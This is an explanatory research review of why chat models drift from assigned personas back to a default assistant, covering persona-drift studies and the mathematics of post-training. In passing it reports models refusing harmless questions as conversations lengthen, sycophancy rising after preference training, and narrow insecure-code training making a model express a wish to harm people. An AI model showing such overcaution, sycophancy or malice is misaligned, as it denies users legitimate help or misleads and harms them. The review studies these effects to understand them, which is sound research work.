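# Why language models revert to the default assistant persona: optimization strength versus single-voice training data

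## The default assistant persona and two explanations for reverting to it

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer users in conversation. Unless the prompt asks for another character, it answers as a polite, well-informed AI helper, which is its default assistant persona. Many uses require a different character, such as a figure from fiction, a tutor who only asks questions, or a named companion whose tone and values the user chooses. Models generally adopt such a character at once, but in long conversations they often revert to the default assistant.

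*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) told the model to be the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. When the first question was how to kill someone painfully, the model replied in florid vampire prose about pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview-style questions, it refused the same request. It also answered a question about what kind of drug crack is with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant," even though the instruction to be Lestat was still in the prompt. The change seems to make the model safer in this case, but the same kind of change would defeat the purpose of a tutor instructed to ask questions and never give answers.

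Reversion is movement from an assigned persona back to the default assistant persona. The nearest term in the literature is "persona drift", which broadly means any gradual change of persona during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for gradual movement away from the personality the provider specified, which is the assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which ties the default persona to a direction in a model's internal activity, use it the same way. A finding of heavy "persona drift" may therefore describe movement away from the assistant, the opposite of what happened to Lestat.

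### How developers make a chat model

Developers first feed a network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters until it predicts well what comes next. For the Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies), this phase ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, before some further specialised training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A network trained this way, called a base model, will continue a villain's speech or a forum quarrel as readily as a helpful reply.

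Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Other models now write many of those answers. For example, Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons in writing before it replies, learned from about 2.27 million examples, and the answers came mostly from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

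The next stage, preference optimization, uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chat model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on these comparisons and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, skips the reward model. Both methods normally discourage the chat model from straying too far from a reference model, an earlier checkpoint.

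The last training stage for many recent models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and training reinforces the answers that succeed. In Olmo 3, this stage also covers general chat, where another language model scores each answer between 0 and 1, so this stage too can favour one way of talking.

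### Optimization strength and homogeneity

One explanation for reversion is optimization strength, meaning how far and how hard training pushes a model towards its objective. Post-training favours a certain way of answering. If it continues long enough, it makes that way more likely and all others less likely, including the voices a persona prompt needs to elicit. If this explanation is right, a model trained more gently on the same examples would revert less.

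The other explanation is assistant-data homogeneity, the degree to which the answers in the training data share one voice, meaning a recognisable tone, stance and self-description. If all the chat-format answers a model learns from come from one character, it gets no training in maintaining another. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be to vary who is speaking in the examples while keeping the amount of training the same. Both explanations could easily apply to the same model.

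Researchers can measure optimization strength in several ways. They can count training steps and look up the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each step. They can also compute the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved since that earlier checkpoint. Developers set the steps and learning rate directly, whereas KL divergence is a result of training and also depends on the content of the data, so it is a less pure measure of strength. In the reinforcement stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty on KL divergence, and the divergence grew gradually over the run. They later extended the run of their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data. This is a rare natural test because it changes the amount of training and little else, but their evaluation suite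 covers areas such as mathematics, coding and knowledge and doesn't test whether the model holds a persona.

The simplest measure of homogeneity is the number of models that wrote the answers. *OLMo-Detect* records that the preference data for Olmo 2, the previous generation, drew on 20 outside models as well as Olmo 2's own intermediate checkpoints. For Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote all the preferred answers. But the count can mislead, because a single judge, GPT-4o, scored the Olmo 2 candidates, and the highest scorer became the preferred answer. The spread of voices matters more, meaning how much the answers differ in tone, stance and self-description. That spread is narrow if all 20 models write in the same manner.

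Another measure is the share of examples conditioned on a persona, meaning that the prompt asks for a character and the answer plays it. Developers sometimes reduce this share on purpose. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contains a lot of role-play, so Ettinger and colleagues capped every character at ten instances in their reinforcement learning data. Before the cap, a character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in 57,819 samples. Dataset names don't reliably indicate this share. The fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model include 223,123 examples from a set with "Persona" in its name, but those personas are used to vary the requests, and QwQ-32B answers all of them.

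### Why the two are hard to separate

An ideal test would vary either the strength of training or the mix of voices in the data while holding the other constant. Ordinary post-training does not isolate either one, because each stage changes the data, the objective and the amount of training at once. If a model maintains personas well after SFT but badly after DPO, the cause could be the DPO objective, the preference pairs or the extra training steps.

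*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example with a different trait, sycophantic agreement, which is a tendency to side with the user. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. When the researchers ran DPO on separate portions of the data, the result depended on the portion, which suggests that the algorithm alone doesn't explain the increase. Pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less sycophancy than pairs that set a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's.

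Comparing whole lines of training has the same problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the loss of variety in models' answers and observes that no earlier work isolates the training method from the training data. It compares Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers directly, because both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but on different data. However, the settings that Ettinger and colleagues published for the 7-billion-parameter models show that the two differ in more than their data.

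| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for SFT | Base model | Think model after its SFT |
| Main sources of SFT answers | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 |
| SFT tokens | 45.4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| SFT learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO pairs | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| DPO learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 104,869 | 171,950 |

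Instruct's DPO learning rate is 12.5 times Think's, while Think's fine-tuning covers about 13 times as many tokens as Instruct's. Instruct also inherits the effects of Think's fine-tuning. If one model held personas better than the other, either explanation could therefore account for the result.

### Trigger, destination and pull

Explaining why models revert means explaining what triggers reversion in a conversation, which persona the model returns to, and how strong the pull towards that persona is. An incident from February 2026 shows that these are separate questions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes "Paul", a personal agent that ran around the clock on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and one day began to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because of a quirk in the software around the model, which supplied the persona when a session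 started but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history stayed in place.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. It occurred in none of 20 sessions when the system prompt included the persona on every turn, and in 37 of 40 when it included the persona only on the opening turn. Removing the instruction was not enough by itself to cause the fault. None of 20 sessions lost the Paul persona when a persona-rich exchange with a human came before the removal, but all ten sessions showed some failure when a single automated status check came before it.

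The trigger doesn't explain why agents that had stopped being Paul called themselves Claude and not something else. Fraile Navarro's explanation is that training instilled a default identity, and the persona instruction keeps the agent away from it. This is plausible, but the resumed sessions still carried a long system prompt from the surrounding program, so that prompt, as well as training, may have influenced the identity the agents fell back on.

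Lestat's case had a different trigger. The instruction was present throughout, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation diluted it. The result was similar. Across the seven models in their study, answers under a persona came to resemble the answers that the same models give with no persona.

Optimization strength and homogeneity are both accounts of training. They mainly try to explain why the model reverts to one particular character when an assigned persona fails, and how much prompting it takes to keep the model away from that character. Neither predicts that a status check in particular could make the model drop the Paul persona. Even on the questions they do address, the disagreement can be hidden by wording that fits both. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* relays the view that a model left without a human partner converges on the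 mode "most reinforced in the training signal". A mode might be the most reinforced because training optimized strongly for it, or because every example displayed it.

### The persona selection model

Both explanations require an account of where the default persona comes from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the general idea to many earlier writers. They argue that a base model has to learn to simulate the people in a text to predict it well. For example, a model that continues a story about two colleagues competing for the same job must keep track of what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore produces many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, places these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

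The forum version of *the persona selection model* states the idea formally, in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that raises the weight of every hypothesis on which the Assistant would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, which the prompt and the conversation narrow further. On this reading, an instruction to be Lestat is more evidence, which comes after post-training and is weighed against all the evidence from it.

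The best support for the homogeneity explanation comes from research on how narrow training generalizes. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it also begins to express a wish to harm people. This broader effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, although the answers are essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain that sabotage is evidence of a malicious character only when it was not requested. This suggests that what a model learns about the speaker depends on what the prompt asked for. By the same logic, examples in which the prompt requests a character could teach a model that its voice should follow the request, while data with one unrequested voice throughout would not.

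Other voices seem to survive post-training, at least outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it continued them as part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. But they also found signs of the Assistant's preferences in text written as the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model prefers and one it disprefers. It continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model typically split its probability about evenly between the two sides. One explanation they consider is leakage, in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, possibly in every persona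 it enacts. If so, a model playing Lestat would show some of the Assistant's traits from its first line.

None of this settles which explanation is correct. In the strictest version of the theory, fine-tuning only conditions the base model on evidence, so what the examples reveal about the speaker should matter most, which favours the homogeneity explanation. Marks and colleagues think that version is too strong, partly because post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack. They expect that post-training on a much larger scale could produce more behaviour that no pretrained character accounts for. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory's predictions got no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Optimization strength therefore remains a possible explanation.

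## Observations of models losing an assigned persona in conversation

The Lestat conversation was one of 252 that Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated using two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, and also answered without a persona as a baseline. Every conversation ran to just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the real conversations in WildChat. Half were persona-directed, with an interviewer asking about topics such as the character's childhood or favourite book, and half were goal-oriented, with a user asking for help with tasks such as making shortbread or planning a four-day trip to Lyon.

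A separate language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fitted the character's background, whether it matched the character's style, and whether it avoided out-of-character remarks, such as a mention of being a language model. One of the researchers rated a sample by hand and came within a point of the judge model's rating 94% of the time. The team also cut each conversation at ten places, from start to end, and asked the model playing the character the same test questions after each cut. These included a personality interview, which the team used to compare the model's answers with the character's known traits and with the baseline's answers.

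All three ratings fell during the conversations, and they fell further in the goal-oriented ones. The personality answers moved away from the character and towards the baseline. A text-mining tool searched for wording that distinguished persona responses from baseline ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston or "As an AI" for the baseline, and found 41% fewer such patterns after the full conversation than at the start. This is good evidence that the personas gave way to the default assistant rather than to general incoherence. The convergence wasn't complete, though. In the interviews, models refused more harmless questions over time, sometimes in character. Gemini, as the teenager Juno MacGuff, wouldn't give out Minnie Mouse's home address, while the baseline explained where she lives.

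Larger models lost less of the persona but still lost some. None of the conversations exceeded a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. The gap between interviews and practical requests remained in conversations of equal length, so what the user talks about matters as well as the conversation's length. The gap probably exists because practical requests, such as asking for a recipe, closely resemble the requests used to train the default assistant. Both explanations of reversion would predict it.

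### The Paul experiments

The agent playing Paul lost its persona much faster. The program around the agent sent it scheduled "heartbeats", automated prompts to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these, the user sent an ordinary greeting through the messaging service Discord. The agent denied having direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else.

The model lost the persona because the program ran resumed turns without it, as the source code showed and a log of the traffic confirmed. The system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the next, and the missing part contained the persona. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had crowded the persona out, but the failure did not recur in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

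The main experiment varied the number of heartbeats and whether the program sent the persona on every turn or only on the first. Each session then received the original greeting. A session failed if the agent answered the human with the heartbeat's acknowledgement code, didn't recognise that the user was writing on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Heartbeats before the greeting | Failures, persona on every turn | Failures, persona on first turn only |
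|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

More heartbeats changed the form of the failure but didn't make it more common. After one heartbeat, half of the agents replied with only the acknowledgement code. After fifteen, none did, and they instead explained in full sentences that the message was for Paul. Restoring the persona for the greeting prevented the failure in all ten sessions of one test and all ten of another, whose prompt omitted a hint that the channel was Discord. The conversation could also maintain the persona for a while without the system prompt, as it did after a persona-rich exchange with a human.

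In the original incident, the user replied "I'm reading you on Discord, mate" and the agent went back to talking normally. The same correction worked in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. One agent dismissed it as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me." Most of the agents that recovered had not become Paul again. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt. In another test, where the greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents called themselves Claude when asked, though none had shown any outward sign of trouble.

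Scoring these answers took some judgement, because even the agents that kept the persona mentioned the model underneath. One called itself "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". The planned scoring didn't clearly cover such replies and the coders disagreed about them, so Fraile Navarro added a rule afterwards to score replies by which identity the agent claims as "I". The conclusion doesn't depend on this rule, since the planned scoring gives 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers only one model in one program, which is a more serious limit. The human exchange also differed from the heartbeat in both content and sender, so it isn't clear whether automation or the lack of personality in the text caused the loss of the persona.

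Identity questions can also mislead in the other direction. In *ContextEcho*, models that had been through a long coding session began to state personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language, that they would normally deny having. They still answered direct questions about their identity much as a standard assistant would, so those questions alone would not have revealed the change, just as a friendly tone hid the change in Paul.

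### Whether the instruction fades

The rival account of reversion is that the persona instruction sits at the start of the conversation and loses influence as text accumulates after it. This requires no special pull towards the assistant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French. Within eight rounds, the copy under test followed its instruction noticeably less.

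Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt held steady within each reply but dropped from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this drop is only correlated with the model losing its instruction. Still, when they artificially raised attention to the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model followed its instructions better, though its score on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. They also found that the copy under test gradually adopted its partner's instruction. This suggests that a model that loses its own instruction doesn't always revert to the default persona and may instead pick up another from the conversation.

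In the simplest version of the account, a model would spread its attention evenly, so a prompt of P tokens would receive a share of P/(P + t) after t further tokens. A 100-token persona would have half of the attention after another 100 tokens and 1% after another 9,900. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the effect by giving a model two different prompts followed by identical text and tracking how far its internal states still differed. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Boosting attention to the prompt slowed the decline sharply, which suggests that dilution of attention is the cause.

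These measurements come from small models, of at most 1.5 billion parameters, that had no chat training. They are therefore limited evidence about modern assistants, but they help separate why a persona weakens from why an assistant replaces it. If a prompt loses influence even in a model that has never learned to be an assistant, fading can explain only the weakening. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) includes both parts in its account of persona loss, in which the persona signal weakens as the dialogue grows and the model's generic tendencies take over.

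Xiang also found that after a model had written 512 tokens freely, a simple classifier could no longer tell from the text which of two wordings the prompt had used, but it could usually still tell which language the prompt was in. For example, the model keeps writing French because the text so far is in French. The same process may explain why a rich conversation preserved Paul and a heartbeat didn't, and why Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters lasted better in interviews than among recipes.

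The Paul experiments are a limited test of fading. Failures did not increase with more heartbeats, as they should have if dilution were the cause. But when the program left the persona out of the system prompt, there was no instruction to dilute, and the failure rate could not rise because it was already 10 out of 10 after one heartbeat. When the persona was present, fifteen status checks probably added little text compared with a system prompt of 44,654 characters. The results do rule out Fraile Navarro's first idea, that repetition wore the persona away, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens over 100 rounds of real conversation.

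*ContextEcho* is a better test of length, although it measures movement away from the assistant persona. It compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler of the same length and found that the real sessions shifted the models' tone more. The shift was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly, whereas gradual dilution would have made it grow. Its measured size varied a lot depending on which model judged it, so the pattern is more reliable than the size. Subject matter also had an effect in *The Assistant Axis*, where conversations about therapy and philosophy moved Qwen 3 32B well away from the assistant persona, while coding and writing barely did.

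If models lose a persona only because the instruction fades, repeating it should fix the problem. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four model judges scored the symptoms visible in each stretch on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

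Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Intervening only after the score had drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The best result, an 87% reduction, came from having another model write a new instruction about the specific behaviours that had changed. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the corrections and the scoring were based on the same list of symptoms.

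Repetition helped, but it didn't restore the persona. Conversations with the full persona repeated on a fixed schedule began at 26.3 and ended at 13.2. The last stretch included a reply written immediately after a repeat, so distance from the instruction can't explain the drop. The student's earlier replies, which mentioned fewer and fewer symptoms, may have set the pattern for later ones, or the student may have run out of symptoms to mention. The scale doesn't measure resemblance to the default assistant, so the study can't show that the models were returning to it.

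### A pull that precedes the conversation

Some of the pull toward the default assistant is present in the first answer, before any conversation history can dilute the persona instructions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old and, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. They also told models to play a student who is bad at mathematics. Qwen 2.5 14B got 91% of school-level problems right in that role, compared with 92.5% when it played a good student.

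The remedy is to run the model with the persona prompt and again with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", then exaggerate the difference. If s is the score the model assigns to a possible next token, the adjusted score is s(persona) + α × [s(persona) − s(default)]. With α set to 1, the weak student's accuracy fell to 31.5% while the good student's stayed at 90%. The model could therefore play a weak student much more convincingly than it did without the adjustment, so something had been outweighing the persona.

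Dong and colleagues reasonably attribute this to post-training, but they tested only finished chat models. The effect's strength varied widely among these models. Under the same instruction to be a weak student, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43% and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 19%. Those models differ from Qwen in data, training methods and amount of training, and any of these could explain the variation. The conversation studies have the same limitation. They can identify what makes a model lose a persona and which character replaces it, but they can't separate the effect of heavy optimization from that of a single voice in the data, because either could leave a finished model with the same strong default.

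## Theory: what harder optimization and a single voice each predict

Finished models can't separate the two explanations, but the mathematics of post-training shows what each one should predict. RLHF trains a model π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model. DPO aims at the same objective, and RLVR does too when it keeps the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. A smaller β means stronger optimization, because the model can move further for the same gain in reward.

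### The ideal solution

This problem has an exact answer, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to study why models lose variety. The best possible model gives each answer y the probability

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the answer's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(y) and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Its first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore at π = π\*.

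Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so the odds of the first against the second equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose that under a persona prompt the reference model uses the persona's voice 60% of the time and the assistant's 40%, odds of 1.5 to 1. If the assistant's voice earns 0.1 more reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the persona's share falls to about 36%. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is exp(−2) and the share falls to 17%.

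If the reward is the same for each voice, the multiplier is 1 and the share stays at 60% for any β. If SFT on a single voice has already cut the persona's share to 20%, that share also stays at 20% under this reward.

| Persona's share in the reference model | β | Share if the reward favours the assistant by 0.1 | Share if the reward is indifferent | Share if the reward favours the persona by 0.1 |
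|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 3% | 20% | 65% |

In this model, stronger optimization only amplifies a preference that the data or the reward supplies. In the last column, lowering β strengthens the persona, and even a persona that starts at 20% overtakes the assistant once β falls below about 0.07. If optimization strength alone caused reversion, lowering β would weaken the persona under any reward.

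Optimization strength may still explain part of the reversion, because two responses rarely receive exactly the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about 10⁴³, and a gap of only 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1. A reward preference for the assistant's manner could therefore remove a persona even if it were too small for anyone to notice in the scores.

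Repeated training also compounds the tilt. If a second round with the same reward uses the first round's result as its reference, two rounds at β = 0.1 leave the persona with 17%, the same as one round at 0.05. Ten rounds leave it with less than 0.01%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of reset lets a model move far from its starting point even under a strong penalty. The β in a published recipe can therefore understate how hard the developers optimized.

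### Whether one voice must win

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the standard objective tends towards a single mode, meaning one kind of answer, even with perfect optimization and unlimited computing power. This happens when the penalty is weak and the rewards differ. It also happens at any penalty strength when good answers earn equal rewards but the reference model gives one of them a much higher probability, because training preserves that imbalance. The researchers call a solution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that definition, if two voices earn equal rewards, a model that starts with a 60:40 split between them stays multimodal, but one that starts at 99:1 isn't multimodal even before training.

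*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because any answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some in the ideal solution. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but both are correct. The KL result has little practical value here, because a persona whose probability falls to one in a million still counts as preserved, even though users would almost never see it.

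GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that fits the idea of an amplified tilt. They raise the reward for good answers that the reference model seldom gives, without needing to weaken the optimization. The equivalent for personas would be to reward staying in character.

### How real training departs from the ideal

The formula describes an end point that real training may never reach. It also doesn't apply directly when there is no KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement stage. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for correctness gets the same reward whether it always gives one correct answer or spreads its probability over all of them, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The path of training then determines which outcome occurs.

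That path favours whichever answer is ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show in a simplified model that the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. If two voices solve problems equally well and both beat the average, the more common voice gets the larger push.

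In one example, a model starts with half its answers right and the persona's voice in 20% of the correct ones. Solving the equation with all wrong answers treated as one option shows that the persona's share of correct answers falls to about 7% by the time errors have fallen to 5%. If that share starts at 60%, it rises to about 73%. A reward that doesn't depend on voice is therefore less safe than the ideal solution suggests, but something else created the lead that training enlarges. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of feedback for three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which amplify the model's existing preference among strategies.

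Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong for chat models in general. Their equation leaves out the KL penalty, and the push toward collapse weakens as the model's average score nears the maximum, because no answer can then beat the average by much. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar winner-take-all result and lists further omissions, including limits on the size of each update and parameters shared between answers. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models on some datasets give answers that vary more than the target.

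Sampling makes it harder for a rare voice to recover. In group-based reinforcement learning, the model writes a small number of answers, K, to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. Lochab and colleagues show that an answer much rarer than 1/K usually doesn't appear in the group. Training then doesn't act on it directly, and it loses probability as other answers gain. With groups of eight, a voice that accounts for 1% of answers is missing from 92% of groups.

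In their small simulation, one correct answer came to dominate even when all correct answers began with equal probability, and which one did so was arbitrary. Reversion is therefore hard to explain by optimization strength alone, because models from many developers fall back on much the same helpful assistant, and an arbitrary process wouldn't produce that agreement. Something else must give the assistant's voice an advantage, and the training data are the obvious candidate.

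The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, so they imply that no amount of training without persona prompts would change a model's answers to persona prompts. But real models use the same parameters for every prompt, and *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this spreads the effect of training. When training makes the sampled answers to one question more likely, it also makes similar answers to related questions more likely, at the expense of correct answers that weren't in the batch. This is probably how training on ordinary requests can weaken a character such as Lestat. It would also fit the fact that models lose the persona faster in practical requests than in interviews. But the analysis takes the relatedness of two prompts as given, so it can't predict how closely a plain request is related to the same request addressed to Lestat.

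The effect of more steps may change direction during training. Huang and colleagues construct a worst case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training drives that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This happens even with no sampling error and a KL penalty towards the starting model. The penalty must be weak enough to permit improvement, so it pulls back strongly only after the damage is severe, and recovery then takes an extremely large number of steps. A persona could therefore fade for a long time even if the reward favoured it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports a toy example suggesting that longer training may begin to raise rare answers after the common ones have converged. Comparing two checkpoints could therefore show a persona either fading or recovering, depending on when they were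 taken.

### What imitation teaches about voice

SFT raises the probability of the example answers, and the model that fits best reproduces the proportions in the data. If 95% of the answers to a certain kind of request are in the assistant's voice, the loss is lowest when the model uses that voice 95% of the time. More training steps bring the model closer to 95% but generally don't push it past that. Reinforcement learning with a reward that favors the assistant's voice keeps raising the share unless a penalty limits it.

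These proportions depend on the prompt, so a model can't learn to link instructions to voices from data without persona instructions. If every example pairs a plain request with an answer from the assistant, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds when a prompt tells it to be Lestat. A model that ignores such instructions fits the examples as well as one that follows them. The base model may have learned the link from novels and scripts, and the link may survive SFT, but the examples do nothing to maintain it.

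Adding voices to the training data teaches a model to follow persona instructions only if the voice in the answers changes with the instruction. If the answers come in ten voices and the prompts never indicate which to use, the model learns to vary its voice at random. If the prompts name characters but every answer stays in the assistant's voice, the model learns to ignore the instruction, which is worse than having no such examples.

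Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, make a related distinction between two parts of the probability of an answer y to a prompt x. R(z | x) is the probability of a kind of content z, such as a topic or intent, and Q(y | x, z) is the probability of the text given that content. Developers mostly want SFT to improve Q, but imitation also copies R from the fine-tuning data, which may cover far fewer kinds of content than the pretraining data did.

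They found that models gave less varied answers the more closely they fitted the fine-tuning data and the more examples they had seen, which is consistent with an effect of strength. Both relationships reversed when the team trained models on documents with labels describing their content, then excluded the labels from the fine-tuning loss so that fine-tuning would not change R. This is good evidence that extra training needn't make a model's answers less varied if it leaves the choice among alternatives intact. It is only indirect evidence about personas, because the team measured variety in things like a story's location and genre, and the method changes pretraining as well as SFT.

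### Typicality bias

Preference data can contain a tilt that nobody intended. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y) + noise,

using the probability of a text under a base model as a measure of its familiarity. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model that supplied the probabilities.

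Substituting this reward into the ideal solution raises the reference probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. When two voices have equal true quality, training raises the odds between them to the same power. At γ = 2, a persona with a 60% share rises to 69%, while one with a 20% share falls to 6%. The bias causes this shift, and a smaller β enlarges it. With α = 0, γ is 1 at every β, so the odds don't change.

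It is less clear that this bias works against personas. A florid vampire monologue is unusual as text but likely after a prompt that asks for a vampire. *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't test whether raters compare a response with text in general or with what the prompt calls for when it assigns a character. The derivation also uses one base model as both the reference model and the measure of familiarity. In practice the reference is usually a model after SFT, and text to which a base model assigns high probability needn't sound like an assistant. Other models also now produce or judge many preference pairs, as in Olmo 3, so evidence about human raters may not apply to those pairs.

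### A correctness reward as a style filter

RLVR can favour some styles over others even though its reward doesn't depend on how a solution sounds. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *PerMix-RLVR*. Their model assumes that an answer consists of a style s and a line of reasoning, that a persona prompt affects the reasoning only through the style, and that the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

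Let μ(s, x) be the chance that the reference model solves problem x in style s. The ideal solution multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones as they were. Averaging over all the answers in a given style produces the filter

π\*(s | c) ∝ π_ref(s | c) × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ(s, x)],

where c is everything in the prompt, including the persona if there is one. Styles in which the model solves more problems gain weight.

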